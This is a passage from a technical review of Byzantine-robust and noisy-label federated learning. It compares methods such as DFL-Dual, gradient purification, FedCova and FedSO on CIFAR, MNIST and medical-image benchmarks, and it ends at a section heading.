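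*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DFL-Dual. Each participant first measures the distance between every pair of models in its neighbourhood, including its own. This measure combines the distance between the models' parameters with the distance between artificial datasets that the participant reconstructs from the models. To make each dataset, the participant starts with dummy images and random labels, then adjusts the images until training on them would change the model much as the neighbour's real data did.

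The participant then clusters the models in two stages. First, for each model, it divides the others into two groups by their distance from that model and selects the group more similar to its own model. It then calculates a "divergence rate" for each model, which is the model's total distance to the selected group divided by the same total for the participant's own model. In the second stage, it divides all the models into two groups by divergence rate and averages only the models in the group more similar to its own.

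Sun and colleagues tested DFL-Dual with ten participants, six of them malicious by default, and strongly heterogeneous data. Under label flipping, a convolutional network trained with DFL-Dual reached 96.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 26.1% with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, DFL-Dual reached 49.1%, close to the 50.0% that plain averaging achieved without an attack. With logistic regression on MNIST, however, two simpler defences did slightly better than DFL-Dual. In a separate test, attackers planted a backdoor and magnified their updates. The backdoor's success rate stayed low even when eight of the ten participants were malicious, although the two good participants were still linked to each other in that test.

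Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Purification*, judge neighbours by their past behaviour. Participants exchange their models and a running estimate of the network's average gradient. Each participant begins by giving equal weight to every member of its neighbourhood, itself included. In each round, it scores neighbour $j$ by $e^{-d_j}$, where $d_j$ is the distance between their gradient estimates, and rescales the scores to add up to one. If $s_j$ is the rescaled score and $w_j$ the current weight, the new weight is

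$$w_j\leftarrow\frac{w_j+s_j}{2}.$$

The participant treats a neighbour as malicious once the neighbour's weight falls to a tenth of its starting value. A neighbour with a score near zero loses half its weight each round, so it crosses the threshold after four rounds. One bad round cannot bring a neighbour from its starting weight to the threshold, which protects good participants with temporary faults.

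Each participant also records everything a neighbour has contributed to its gradient estimate. When it detects a malicious neighbour, it removes that whole contribution at once. It leaves its model parameters unchanged, because later training may correct the harm and keep anything useful.

The main tests used ten fully connected participants, two of them malicious. Under a backdoor attack on MNIST, with digits distributed unevenly among participants, accuracy was 83.5% with gradient purification, 12.7% without a defence, and 82.8% when both attackers were excluded from the start. The attackers also sent false gradient estimates, so the test covers more than bad data. Those estimates probably explain why accuracy was so low without a defence.

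Li and colleagues also tested whether their method, gradient purification, could keep what was useful in a malicious participant's contribution. Four good participants held the digits 2 to 9, and one malicious participant held all the 0s and 1s. It used the 0s for a backdoor attack but labelled the 1s correctly. Excluding it left the other models unable to recognise any 1s, while gradient purification reached 28.4% accuracy on them. The backdoor attack succeeded 8.3% of the time with gradient purification and 5.1% with exclusion. Without a defence, accuracy on 1s was 99.5%, so gradient purification kept only a modest part of what the models could have learned. Slower detection would let the models learn more from a suspect participant, but would also give it more time to do harm.

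In another MNIST test, gradient purification and four rival defences all reached about 91% accuracy with the same detection method, but all five fell to 10% without it.

### Rare data or wrong data?

A participant with rare but correct data can have a higher average loss than one with many wrong labels. Wu and colleagues give the example of a cancer hospital, which has more malignant cases than a general hospital. Suppose the shared model gives healthy scans a 90% probability of being healthy and malignant scans only a 20% probability of being malignant. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label.

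| | Cancer hospital | General hospital |
|---|---|---|
| True condition | 80% malignant, 20% healthy | All healthy |
| Wrong labels | None | 40% labelled malignant |
| Average loss | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| Loss on scans labelled healthy | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Loss on scans labelled malignant | 1.61 | 2.30 |

The average loss makes the cancer hospital look worse, although all its labels are correct. The losses per class correctly identify the general hospital.

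Losses per class are less helpful when the wrong labels match the model's bias. In this example, a malignant scan labelled healthy has a loss of 0.22, compared with 1.61 if labelled correctly. If a tenth of the scans that a hospital labels healthy are really malignant, its loss for that class rises only from 0.105 to 0.117. A hospital that misses cancers could therefore appear to have cleaner data than one that diagnoses them correctly.

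FedNoRo also assumes that scans of the same disease look similar at every hospital. Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because medical imaging follows standard protocols, but an unusual scanner could raise the loss in every class even if all the labels were right. If only one participant holds a class, its loss for that class can't be compared with any other participant's. FedNoRo fills in missing losses with the lowest one reported, so all participants would get the same value for that class.

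FedNIA's random inputs do not solve this problem either. They can show that a model reacts unusually, but not whether its output is right, because a random input has no correct answer. Hallaji and colleagues say that extreme data imbalance may challenge their method.

A participant that uses its own model as the standard may also misjudge its neighbours. If its data is unusual, it may distrust typical neighbours. Two hospitals that make the same labelling mistake may trust each other and reject neighbours with correct labels.

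### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when bad participants are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are bad, and a server flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. It flags nine of each, so half the flags are wrong. The table applies the same rates to federations with different numbers of bad participants.

| Bad participants out of 100 | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Wrong flags |
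|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 30 | 27 | 7 | 21% |
| 60 | 54 | 4 | 7% |

Tests in which most participants are bad therefore make flags seem more reliable than they would be in a mostly clean federation. In Wu and colleagues' test, FedCorr's signal wrongly flagged five of 14 clean participants. At that rate, a server with 90 clean participants and ten bad ones would wrongly flag about 32 of the clean ones. Even if it caught all ten bad ones, about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

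A method that always divides participants into two groups will flag someone even when all the data are good. FedNIA's threshold can keep everyone, but if the errors followed a normal distribution, it would still exclude about one in 50 good participants each round.

A high share of false alarms may be acceptable. In the example with ten bad participants, excluding all 18 flagged participants leaves 82, of which one is bad. The global contamination rate falls from 10% to 1.2%, and losing nine good participants hardly matters if the others have similar data. But good participants with rare data are the most likely to be flagged, so the nine could include every participant with examples of a rare class.

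False alarms also accumulate if flags are permanent. If a good participant has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged in each round, independently of earlier rounds, it has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 rounds. FedNIA avoids permanent exclusion by re-evaluating every model in each round.

Without a server, wrongly rejecting good participants can also break up the network. Suppose 100 participants form a ring, with ten bad ones in random positions. About 81 links then join two good participants. If each end has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting the other, about 15 of those links stop working in at least one direction. Good participants could end up in small groups that learn little from one another.

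### Trusted test data and hidden models

Correctly labelled test data can help distinguish rare data from wrong data. If a server tests each model on trusted examples of a rare class, a model trained on correct examples of that class should do better than one trained on wrong labels. But Jiang and colleagues call it a "hard assumption" that a server has a perfectly labelled dataset. Hallaji and colleagues add that a fixed test set assumes the data will not change over time, which is often unrealistic.

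Rare classes are also the hardest to test. With ten test images of a class, a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so an apparent drop of ten points could easily be chance. With 400 images, the standard error is 1.5 points. Without a server, a participant could test its neighbours' models on its own data, but it would then favour neighbours with similar data.

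Detection can also conflict with privacy. Secure aggregation is a form of encryption that lets a server learn the sum of the participants' models but not the individual models. For example, if two participants have the values 4 and 6, they can agree on a secret number, 57. One sends $4+57=61$ and the other sends $6-57=-51$. The server can add these to get the correct sum, 10, but cannot recover either value.

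LFighter and FedNIA cannot work in their usual form under secure aggregation, because they examine individual models. FedCorr and FedNS could in principle still collect their scores separately. FedNoRo could do the same for detection, but its later averaging step compares individual models. The summary numbers can also reveal what a participant's data contains. For example, a hospital with no loss value to report for a disease must have no cases of it in its data.

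A possible compromise is for the server to test the sum of the models in each small group, without seeing the individual models. If 10 of 100 participants are bad and the server forms random groups of ten, about two thirds of the groups will contain at least one bad participant. Rejecting those groups would also remove most of the good participants.

In ordinary serverless training, neighbours can see one another's models. DFL-Dual also reconstructs artificial data from these models, using a technique adapted from an attack that recovers private training data. Sun and colleagues report that inferring private information from their reconstructed images is nearly impossible, but this applies only to their modified technique. A curious neighbour with access to the same models could try a stronger attack.

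## Can training tolerate or correct wrong labels?

Training can tolerate a good deal of label noise and correct some of it, at least when a server coordinates the participants. With 40% simulated label errors, one method from 2026 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73% to 88%, and nine of those 15 points came from changing the loss function. The gains are less dependable when people made the errors, as the same methods rank in almost reverse order in two comparisons on human-labelled CIFAR-10. There seem to be no tests in networks without a server.

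### Making the loss less sensitive

Cross-entropy is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the label. It has no upper limit, and it pulls hardest on the labels that the model finds least plausible, which include most of the wrong ones. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term in which prediction and label swap roles. The swap calls for the logarithm of zero for every class except the labelled one, so the method substitutes a fixed number, $-A$. The loss becomes

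$$\ell=-\alpha\ln p_y+\beta A\,(1-p_y).$$

In their benchmark FNBench, Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, as do Peng, Zeng and colleagues. The table uses these values with $A=4$ and the earlier model, which assigns probabilities of 90% to "3" and 5% to "8" for an image of a 3. It shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the labelled class. The push is $1-p_y$ for cross-entropy and $(1-p_y)(\alpha+\beta A p_y)$ for the symmetric version.

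| Label on the image | Cross-entropy | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 8 (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Under cross-entropy, the wrong label pulls 9.5 times as hard as the correct one. Under symmetric cross-entropy, it pulls about three quarters as hard.

Symmetric noise also doesn't move the minimum of the second term. As the earlier formula showed, such noise shrinks the clean loss and adds a multiple of the summed losses for all possible labels. For the second term, that sum is always $A(C-1)$ because the predicted probabilities add up to one, so the noise adds only a constant. The noise still shifts the cross-entropy term, but that term has a tenth of the weight.

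The loss depends only on $p_y$, so it also weakens the push from correct labels to which the model gives a low probability. If the model gives an oddly written 8 a 5% probability of being an 8, the correct label gets the same weak push of 0.29 as a wrong label with that probability. With many classes, every label starts with a low probability. An untrained model gives each of ten classes 10%, and symmetric cross-entropy then pushes half as hard as cross-entropy. With 100 classes, it pushes about a seventh as hard. This may be why it scored two to four points below FedAvg on CIFAR-100 in Jiang and colleagues' tests with 20% symmetric noise on average, although it scored five to six points above FedAvg at 40%.

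### Keeping the low-loss examples

Networks usually learn correct labels before wrong ones, so a low loss early in training suggests that a label is correct. Co-teaching uses this signal by training two networks per participant. In each batch, each network picks the examples with its lowest losses, and the other network trains on them.

Jiang and colleagues chose to drop the same fraction of examples, 20%, for every participant. A participant with perfect labels therefore loses a fifth of its good data, while one with 60% wrong labels still trains on data that is at least half wrong.

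Dropping high-loss examples can also remove rare classes. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *FedRG* that a model trained on unbalanced data favours the common classes, so examples of rare ones have high losses even when their labels are right. Suppose a participant has 800 correctly labelled 3s (typical loss 0.05), 100 3s mislabelled as 8s (3.0) and 100 correctly labelled 7s (1.6). Dropping the 20% of examples with the highest losses removes all the mislabelled 3s, but also every 7.

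Memorisation causes the opposite error, making wrong labels look trustworthy. In Peng, Zeng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, a model that had trained on the wrong labels predicted 59% of them, while a model that had trained only on other images predicted 0.6%. But with a cut-off at 50% probability, the second model also rejected 71% of the correct labels.

### Replacing suspect labels

Label correction keeps the image but replaces its label with the model's prediction. In FedCorr, Xu and colleagues first flag noisy participants, then flag the high-loss examples in their data. They fine-tune the shared model on the clean participants, use it to relabel the other participants' data, and finish with ordinary training on all the data.

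FedELC, from *Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (2024), gradually changes the labels of participants it has flagged, adjusting them along with the model during training. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by ignoring the original labels of high-loss examples, so that those labels cannot influence the correction.

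A model that corrects labels can turn its own mistakes into training data. If it confidently misclassifies a fifth of the 8s as 3s, it will relabel 200 out of 1,000 correct 8s, and the next model will be trained on a consistent error. Peng, Zeng and colleagues compared relabelling doubtful examples with reducing their weight. Relabelling lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100. Reducing an example's weight requires only a judgement that its label may be wrong, while relabelling also requires choosing the right label, which on CIFAR-100 is one of 99 alternatives.

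Rare classes are also a problem when relabelling depends on a confidence threshold. Ye, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *FedGSCA*, note that a fixed threshold excludes rare diseases because the model is seldom sure of them, so they lower the threshold for classes with low average confidence. Taken literally, however, their formula divides by the number of all clean examples, not the number in the class, so rarer classes also get lower thresholds. If a model calls 90% of scans healthy with 95% confidence and 10% malignant with 60% confidence, a starting threshold of 90% drops to about 6% for "malignant". With two classes, the winning prediction always has at least 50% confidence, so every suspect scan that the model calls malignant would get that label. To avoid committing too early, Ye and colleagues also let an example keep a set of plausible labels instead of a single replacement.

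### Slowing memorisation

Regularisation makes it harder for a model to fit unusual labels, without changing the labels themselves. FedProx, originally a method for heterogeneous data, adds the penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$ to the local loss, where $w_t$ is the model that the participant received at the start of the round. Fitting individual wrong labels takes the model far from $w_t$, so the penalty discourages it. However, the penalty also restricts learning from a participant's unusual but correct data. With human label errors on CIFAR-10 and a randomly varying mix of classes, FedProx scored 79% and FedAvg 73%. With simulated errors and only a few classes per participant, FedProx scored 56% and FedAvg 60%.

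FedLSR, the method introduced in *Towards Federated Learning against Noisy Labels via Local Self-Regularization*, regularises each participant's predictions and "sharpens" them, raising the probability of the most likely class. On CIFAR-10, with 40% symmetric noise on average and a few classes per participant, it reached 56% accuracy, the best of all methods and 17 points above FedAvg. On CIFAR-100 it never exceeded 7.1%, whether the label errors were simulated or human. Jiang and colleagues cite a follow-up study that attributes this to the sharpening. When a model spreads its predictions over 100 classes, the most likely one may be little more than a guess, and sharpening makes the model more confident in it.

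### Eighteen methods compared

FNBench is the broadest comparison. It covers 18 methods: three general federated methods, four robust aggregators, six methods designed for noisy labels on one computer, and five designed for noisy labels in federated training. The table compares FedAvg with the best method in each of eight tests, where the mix of classes varied randomly between participants. The scores are F1 in per cent, except for Clothing1M, where they are accuracies.

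| Data and errors | FedAvg | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 62.7 | FedELC, 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 44.5 | FedELC, 57.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 39.6 | Co-teaching, 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 26.1 | FedELC, 32.1 |
| News articles, 20% symmetric | 63.1 | Symmetric cross-entropy, 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 73.0 | FedELC, 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 55.6 | FedExP, 56.5 |
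| Clothing1M, errors from web labels | 69.3 | RFL, 71.8 |

FedExP takes larger averaging steps on the server and has no defence against noise. RFL makes participants agree on where the centre of each class lies in the network's representations. RFL had the best result on Clothing1M but scored below 8% in every test with simulated errors on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it could not locate 100 centres reliably.

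No method performed best in every test. With simulated label errors, FedELC came first in nine of the 12 CIFAR-10 tests and Co-teaching in six of the 12 CIFAR-100 tests, while the robust aggregators came first in none of the 24. With human labelling errors, the three general methods came first in five of eight tests, and FedAvg came first in both IID tests.

Tsouvalas and colleagues also report smaller gains on human errors than on simulated ones. Their framework, FedLN, offers separate remedies for weak and powerful devices. It improved results by 22% on average with 60% simulated noise, but by only 4.8% on human-labelled data. The lower noise rate in the human labels probably explains part of the difference.

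Rankings of methods on human labelling errors may not carry over from one benchmark to another. Two benchmarks, one by Jiang and colleagues and the other by Peng, Zeng and colleagues, tested methods on human-labelled CIFAR-10 with the same kind of heterogeneous split. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Method | Jiang and colleagues | Peng, Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FedELC | 82.3 | 70.0 |
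| FedNoRo | 81.4 | 65.2 |
| FedProx | 79.2 | 67.1 |
| FedAvg | 73.0 | 68.9 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.4 | 79.3 |
| Co-teaching | 59.7 | 75.2 |

The length of training may explain much of this. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, each participant made about 60 passes through its data over 120 rounds, with a tenth of the participants training in each round. In Peng, Zeng and colleagues' tests, all 20 participants trained in every round, and the CIFAR-100 runs lasted at least 250 rounds. Longer training gives FedAvg more time to memorise wrong labels, and it gives a model whose loss function slows early learning time to catch up. A gain over FedAvg therefore means little unless we know how long FedAvg trained. The choice of settings could matter too, since FedELC's developers took part in FNBench and knew how to tune their own method.

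### What the methods cost

Symmetric cross-entropy adds almost no computation. FedNoRo and FedELC need one extra pass over the local data per round to measure losses, without updating the model. If updating takes twice as much computation as predicting, a common rule of thumb, the extra pass adds about 7% to the computation for five local epochs. Co-teaching doubles computation and communication because each participant trains and sends two models.

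Measured times can be much longer than these counts suggest. In *FedCova*, Zhong, Zhang and Yuan (2026) timed several methods on one graphics processor. FedAvg took 290 minutes. Co-teaching took 4.2 times as long as FedAvg, DivideMix (which also trains two networks) 5.2 times, FedNoRo 2.3 times, FedCorr 2.2 times and their own method 1.6 times.

### FedCova

FedCova drops cross-entropy altogether. Its network turns each image into 128 numbers, called features, and describes each class by the covariance of its features, meaning the directions in which they vary. Zhong and colleagues avoid class averages because wrong labels bias them. Each participant minimises

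$$\sum_j \frac{B_j}{2B}\ln\det\Sigma_j-\frac12\ln\det\Sigma,$$

where $B_j$ of the $B$ images in a batch carry label $j$, $\Sigma_j$ is the covariance of their features and $\Sigma$ is that of the whole batch. The determinant measures how much space a cloud of features fills. Training therefore makes each class compact and the whole batch spread out, which pushes classes into different directions.

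Suppose two equally common classes have feature variances of (4, 0.2) and (0.2, 3). Their covariance determinants are 0.8 and 0.6, while the combined data has variances of (2.1, 1.6) and a determinant of 3.36. The loss is −0.79. If the labels were random, both classes would look like the combined data and the loss would be 0.

A few wrong labels can badly distort a cloud that has little variance in one direction. If they raise the smaller variance of the first class from 0.2 to 0.4, the determinant of its covariance matrix doubles. FedCova therefore adds a constant to the variance in every direction. With a constant of 1, the same error raises the determinant by only 17%.

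Participants send their class covariances to the server with their models, and the server combines them into a shared classifier. From round 200, the participants with the most noise also relabel their images every 30 rounds. Before relabelling, the noisiest of them subtract their own contribution from the shared covariances, so that their labels are not checked against statistics computed from those same labels.

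In a test on CIFAR-10 with 34% wrong labels, held by 60% of the participants, FedCova reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for FedAvg and 77.1% for FedNed, which needs a clean public dataset. Relabelling cut the share of wrong labels to 11%, but FedCova still reached 77.9% without it. Removing the added constant lowered accuracy more, to 69.5%.

The evidence from real labelling errors is weaker. On Clothing1M, Zhong and colleagues reported 61.4% accuracy for FedCova and 41.1% for FedAvg, but Jiang and colleagues reported 69.3% for FedAvg on the same dataset in FNBench. The figures are not directly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues counted each run's best round, while Zhong and colleagues averaged the last five. Even so, a 20-point gain over a baseline this low does not show that FedCova would beat well-tuned FedAvg. Zhong and colleagues also did not compare FedCova with symmetric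 cross-entropy.

### Second opinions on labels

FedSO, a method by Peng, Zeng and colleagues, gives labels less weight in training when they are less likely to be correct. Each participant splits its data into halves A and B. The federation trains one "teacher" model on all the A halves and another on all the B halves, and each teacher predicts labels for the halves it did not train on. Each participant then estimates how often it holds each class and how often it mistakes one class for another. FedSO combines these estimates with the teachers' predictions to calculate the probability that each label is correct. Finally, the federation trains a new model on all the original labels, weighting each by this probability and using symmetric cross-entropy.

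If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the weight $w$ of label $j$ as

$$\frac{w}{1-w}=\frac{q_j}{1-q_j}\times\frac{T(j\mid j)}{\sum_{c\ne j}\alpha_c\,T(j\mid c)}.$$

Here $q_j$ is the teacher's probability for the label $j$, $T(j\mid c)$ is the chance that this participant labels an example of class $c$ as $j$, and $\alpha_c$ is the teacher's probability for $c$ if $j$ is wrong.

In an example with 100 classes and a noise rate of 40%, the teacher gives the participant's label $j$ a probability of only 5%. If the participant spreads its errors evenly, any particular mistake is rare, so the second factor is $0.6/(0.4/99)\approx148$ and the label gets a weight of 0.89. If the participant always chooses $j$ when it mislabels the teacher's preferred classes, the factor is $0.6/0.4=1.5$ and the weight is 0.07. How far to trust a label therefore depends on the participant's pattern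 of errors as well as the teacher's prediction.

Peng, Zeng and colleagues' results show what each step adds. The table gives accuracy in per cent with 40% simulated errors.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with cross-entropy | 72.8 | 40.7 |
| With symmetric cross-entropy | 81.8 | 54.6 |
| With pretraining on unlabelled images as well | 82.1 | 62.4 |
| With label weights as well (FedSO) | 87.8 | 68.0 |

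The new loss accounts for more than half of the total gain in both cases and adds almost no computation. The label weights add nearly six points, but the two teachers require as much computation as 54 extra rounds on the full data, or 18 if their training stops early.

On labels with human errors, FedSO reached 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, four points above symmetric cross-entropy, and 61.4% on CIFAR-100, nearly three points above FedRG. The CIFAR-10 lead may be partly due to pretraining, since most of the other methods started without it. When Peng, Zeng and colleagues gave all methods the same pretrained start in the CIFAR-10 test with simulated errors, FedSO's lead over the next-best method fell from 4.1 to 1.6 points.

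FedRG also pretrains without labels. It groups images by their representations and treats a label as unreliable if the image falls in groups that are unusual for that class. In Wen and colleagues' test with 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it reached 63.3%, compared with 59.2% for symmetric cross-entropy. In Peng, Zeng and colleagues' tests with human labelling errors, it was 1.4 points behind symmetric cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 points ahead on CIFAR-100. FedSO therefore keeps its advantage over this simple loss when the errors are human, but FedRG does so on only one of the two datasets.

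### Running the remedies between neighbours

Wen and colleagues point out that a noise-tolerant loss works entirely on the participant's side. It has fewer requirements than the other remedies. It doesn't need a server, clean data or a particular number of participants, so it could run unchanged in a serverless network.

| Method | What it needs | What could replace the server |
|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | Two models per participant | Neighbours exchange both models |
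| FedProx | A shared model to stay close to | The participant's latest neighbourhood average |
| FedNoRo, FedELC | Loss summaries from many participants | Summaries passed along the network |
| FedNed | A clean public dataset | A copy for every participant |
| FedCova | Covariances from all participants | Repeated averaging between neighbours |
| FedSO | Two jointly trained teachers | Two extra serverless training runs of many rounds, one per teacher |

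*FedRN* (2022) lets participants learn from "reliable neighbours", which are models that the server stores and hands out. Without a server, each participant would have to choose from the few models its network neighbours send. *FedSIR* (Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) has participants with clean labels supply references that those with noisy labels use to relabel their data. In a sparse network, a participant with noisy labels may have no neighbour with clean ones.

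Some methods also need every participant to train in every round. Jiang and colleagues left one early-learning method out of FNBench for this reason. Zhong and colleagues, and Peng, Zeng and colleagues, tested their methods only with full participation. Serverless networks often have full participation, but not if the participants are phones that go offline.

FedCova's self-exclusion would be hard to reproduce. Suppose participants A, B and C are connected in a line, A–B–C, and let $a$ and $b$ be the covariances of A and B for some class, with equal numbers of images. After one averaging step, A holds $\tfrac23a+\tfrac13b$. If A treats this as the average of all three participants and subtracts its own share, it gets $\tfrac12a+\tfrac12b$, so half of the supposedly external judgement still comes from A itself. More averaging steps would fix this but require extra messages. The features must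 also mean the same thing in every model, which is less certain when the models differ.

No FedSO teacher trains on the labels it judges, and that would stay true whoever does the averaging. But the teachers also rely on averaging many participants with different habits, which dilutes each one's mistakes. If a participant has only a few neighbours and they make the same mistakes it does, its teacher would probably repeat them. In Peng, Zeng and colleagues' earlier server-based test with shared wrong classes, the CIFAR-10 teacher agreed with 11% of the wrong labels instead of 5%. FedSO still lost only half a point of accuracy, so it may tolerate some shared mistakes.

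These are predictions, since FNBench and the three 2026 methods all used a server. The closest serverless work is *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, in which participants weight one another's predictions by trust until they agree on labels for a shared set of unlabelled data. This provably limits the harm from bad models, but it requires that extra dataset and doesn't correct the wrong labels that participants already hold.

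## What has happened with real data and open participation?

Real annotation errors in medical images usually lower the overall accuracy of models trained with plain averaging by only a few points, and specialised training methods recover a small part of that loss. Anyone can now join some language-model training runs, and their models roughly match older ones trained in data centres. But participants in those runs supply computing power for training on public text, so the runs are weak evidence about the effects of bad private data. Networks without a central server provide even less evidence, and the main example comes from a company that tested its own method.

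### Models that travel between clinics

*A novel decentralized federated learning approach* (Nguyen, Dakka and colleagues, 2022) describes a serverless method for medical data, developed at the company Presagen. Each participant first trains a "teacher" model on its own data. "Student" models travel from one participant to the next and train on the local data at each stop. Their loss function uses knowledge distillation, rewarding them for matching both the local labels and the teachers' predictions. Finally, the students jointly teach one last model using another set of images, called the transfer set.

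The researchers first tried this with photographs of cats and dogs. Five participants held 720 training images each, half of them cats. The researchers relabelled half of the cat images as dogs and a tenth of the dog images as cats, so 30% of all labels were wrong. The table gives percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Training | Clean labels, overall | Noisy labels, overall | Noisy labels, cats | Noisy labels, dogs |
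|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 98.4 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 93.3 |
| Serverless, with the final distillation | 98.4 | 78.0 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| Serverless, students vote without it | 98.6 | 73.8 | 48.5 | 99.1 |

The serverless method beat pooled training by 2.7 points on noisy labels, but without the final distillation it was 1.5 points worse. The gain therefore seems to come from distillation, not from keeping the data apart. Confirming this would require distilling the pooled model in the same way, which the researchers did not do. The transfer set of 2,000 extra, correctly labelled images also gave the final model an advantage over pooled training.

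None of the three noisy models would be usable for recognising cats, since guessing would get half of them right. Half the cats were labelled as dogs, so the training data contain almost no information about which label is correct for a cat. Nearly all of the 2.7-point gain came from recognising dogs better.

A later experiment is more convincing because it used no clean transfer set. Fifteen participants formed three groups, and the final model was sent to each participant five times, using the noisy local data as its transfer set. Its accuracy was 77.0% with one epoch per visit and 79.9% with two, compared with 75.3% for pooled training. With one epoch per visit, it also recognised 75% of the cats. In a related test with a single long visit to each participant, accuracy fell below that of pooled training because the model overfitted the local data and forgot what it had learned elsewhere.

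These scores depend heavily on when training stops. Nguyen and colleagues chose the version of each model that did best on validation images, which also had noisy labels. When they instead chose the version that did best on the test images, which nobody could do in practice, pooled training rose from 75.3% to 83.3%. That eight-point gain is larger than the serverless method's lead in this experiment, but the serverless models improved by about as much, so the lead hardly changed.

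### The embryo images

The medical test used 2,193 embryo images from five fertility clinics, each of which contributed 167 to 789. An embryo counted as viable if it led to a pregnancy. The "non-viable" labels are therefore unreliable, since a healthy embryo can fail for reasons to do with the patient, such as severe endometriosis.

The researchers tested each model on 1,198 images with these unreliable labels, and again on the 913 left after an automatic cleaning method removed suspected errors. The second column below shows the accuracy of a model that calls every embryo viable, calculated from the number of images in each class.

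| Test images | Always "viable" | Pooled training | Serverless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With unreliable labels | 56.8% | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| After cleaning | 70.2% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Serverless training was ahead by about three images in each test, which is too few to distinguish the methods. With both classes weighted equally, pooled training was ahead on the cleaned images, by 71.4% to 71.0%. The results support the conclusion that the clinics lost almost no accuracy by keeping their images apart.

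It is unclear whether the model is usable. On the cleaned images it recognised 84% of viable embryos but only 58% of non-viable ones, and its overall accuracy was six percentage points higher than always answering "viable" would achieve. These figures may be too high, because cleaning removed almost half of the images labelled non-viable, and some of those may have been hard cases with correct labels. The paper also does not report the accuracy of models that clinics trained alone on embryo images, so a clinic could not tell from it whether joining was worthwhile.

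### Annotation errors in medical scans

*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test of real errors, although a server coordinated the training. In segmentation, a model marks which parts of an image belong to an organ or tumour. Annotators may draw an outline differently, overlook a tumour, mark one that isn't there, or confuse two kinds of tissue.

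The benchmark has six datasets of 120 to 2,121 images each. They cover chest CT scans, photographs of the retina, microscope images of prostate tissue, scans of mice with tumours, and two collections of MR scans (MMIS and MMIA). The researchers divided each dataset among three to five participants, for example by hospital or scanner manufacturer.

For most datasets, several experts had marked the same images. A randomly chosen expert's version served as the noisy label and the experts' consensus as the clean one. In MMIA, the noisy labels came from software and the clean ones from an expert. These noisy labels are closer to the clean ones than random labels would be, because an expert's outline usually overlaps with the consensus.

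The table shows Dice scores for FedAvg in four situations, and for a method called FedSelect in the hardest one. The Dice score is the F1 score applied to the individual points of an image, here multiplied by 100. The models' predictions were always compared with clean labels.

| Dataset | Clean labels | Half of each participant's labels noisy | Some participants entirely noisy | All labels noisy | FedSelect, all noisy |
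|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 56.4 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 50.3 |
| Retina | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Prostate tissue | 32.1 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Mouse tumours | 92.5 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| MMIS | 81.2 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| MMIA | 68.3 | 61.5 | 63.3 | 63.1 | 67.8 |

Even with noisy labels throughout, FedAvg lost 1.5 to 7.1 points. The resulting scores ranged from 31 to 91, so task difficulty affected whether a model was usable far more than label errors did. The prostate model was poor even with clean labels. Pathologists disagreed so much about the prostate images that the consensus itself may be unreliable.

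FedSelect gives more weight to examples and participants that appear useful, based on how their losses change during training. Each participant sets aside some of its own data to help judge this, so the method needs no outside set of clean labels. Bujotzek and colleagues ranked it first overall, but its average lead over FedAvg across the six datasets was only 1.3 points with noisy labels throughout and 1.5 points with clean labels. Since the lead was no larger with noisy labels, FedSelect may train better models in general.

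FedSelect's main rival was IOP-FL, which adapts the shared model to each participant. IOP-FL had the highest or joint highest Dice score in 11 of the 24 combinations of dataset and situation, compared with six for FedSelect, but it did badly on prostate tissue. IOP-FL also had most of the gains in Dice score over FedAvg that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. FedSelect's significant gains were mainly in finding the right number of separate structures, which matters if a missed tumour is worse than an imprecise outline.

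FedCorr, the label-correction method described earlier, had the best scores on prostate tissue but did worse than FedAvg on the retina images in every situation. Even with clean labels, it scored 82.2 on the retina images, 11 points below FedAvg. Correcting labels can therefore lower scores more than the errors do.

The benchmark also adds evidence on how the distribution of bad data affects accuracy. On chest CT, making half of every participant's labels noisy did no measurable harm. Making all the labels noisy for two of the four participants lowered the score by almost four points, although this affected only 29% of the images. In the experiment with altered 9s, spreading the bad images more widely did more harm, but it also left most participants without any genuine 9s. In both cases, the most harmful arrangement left more participants without any good examples of the affected kind, which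 may matter more than how widely the bad data are spread.

### Paying for useful updates

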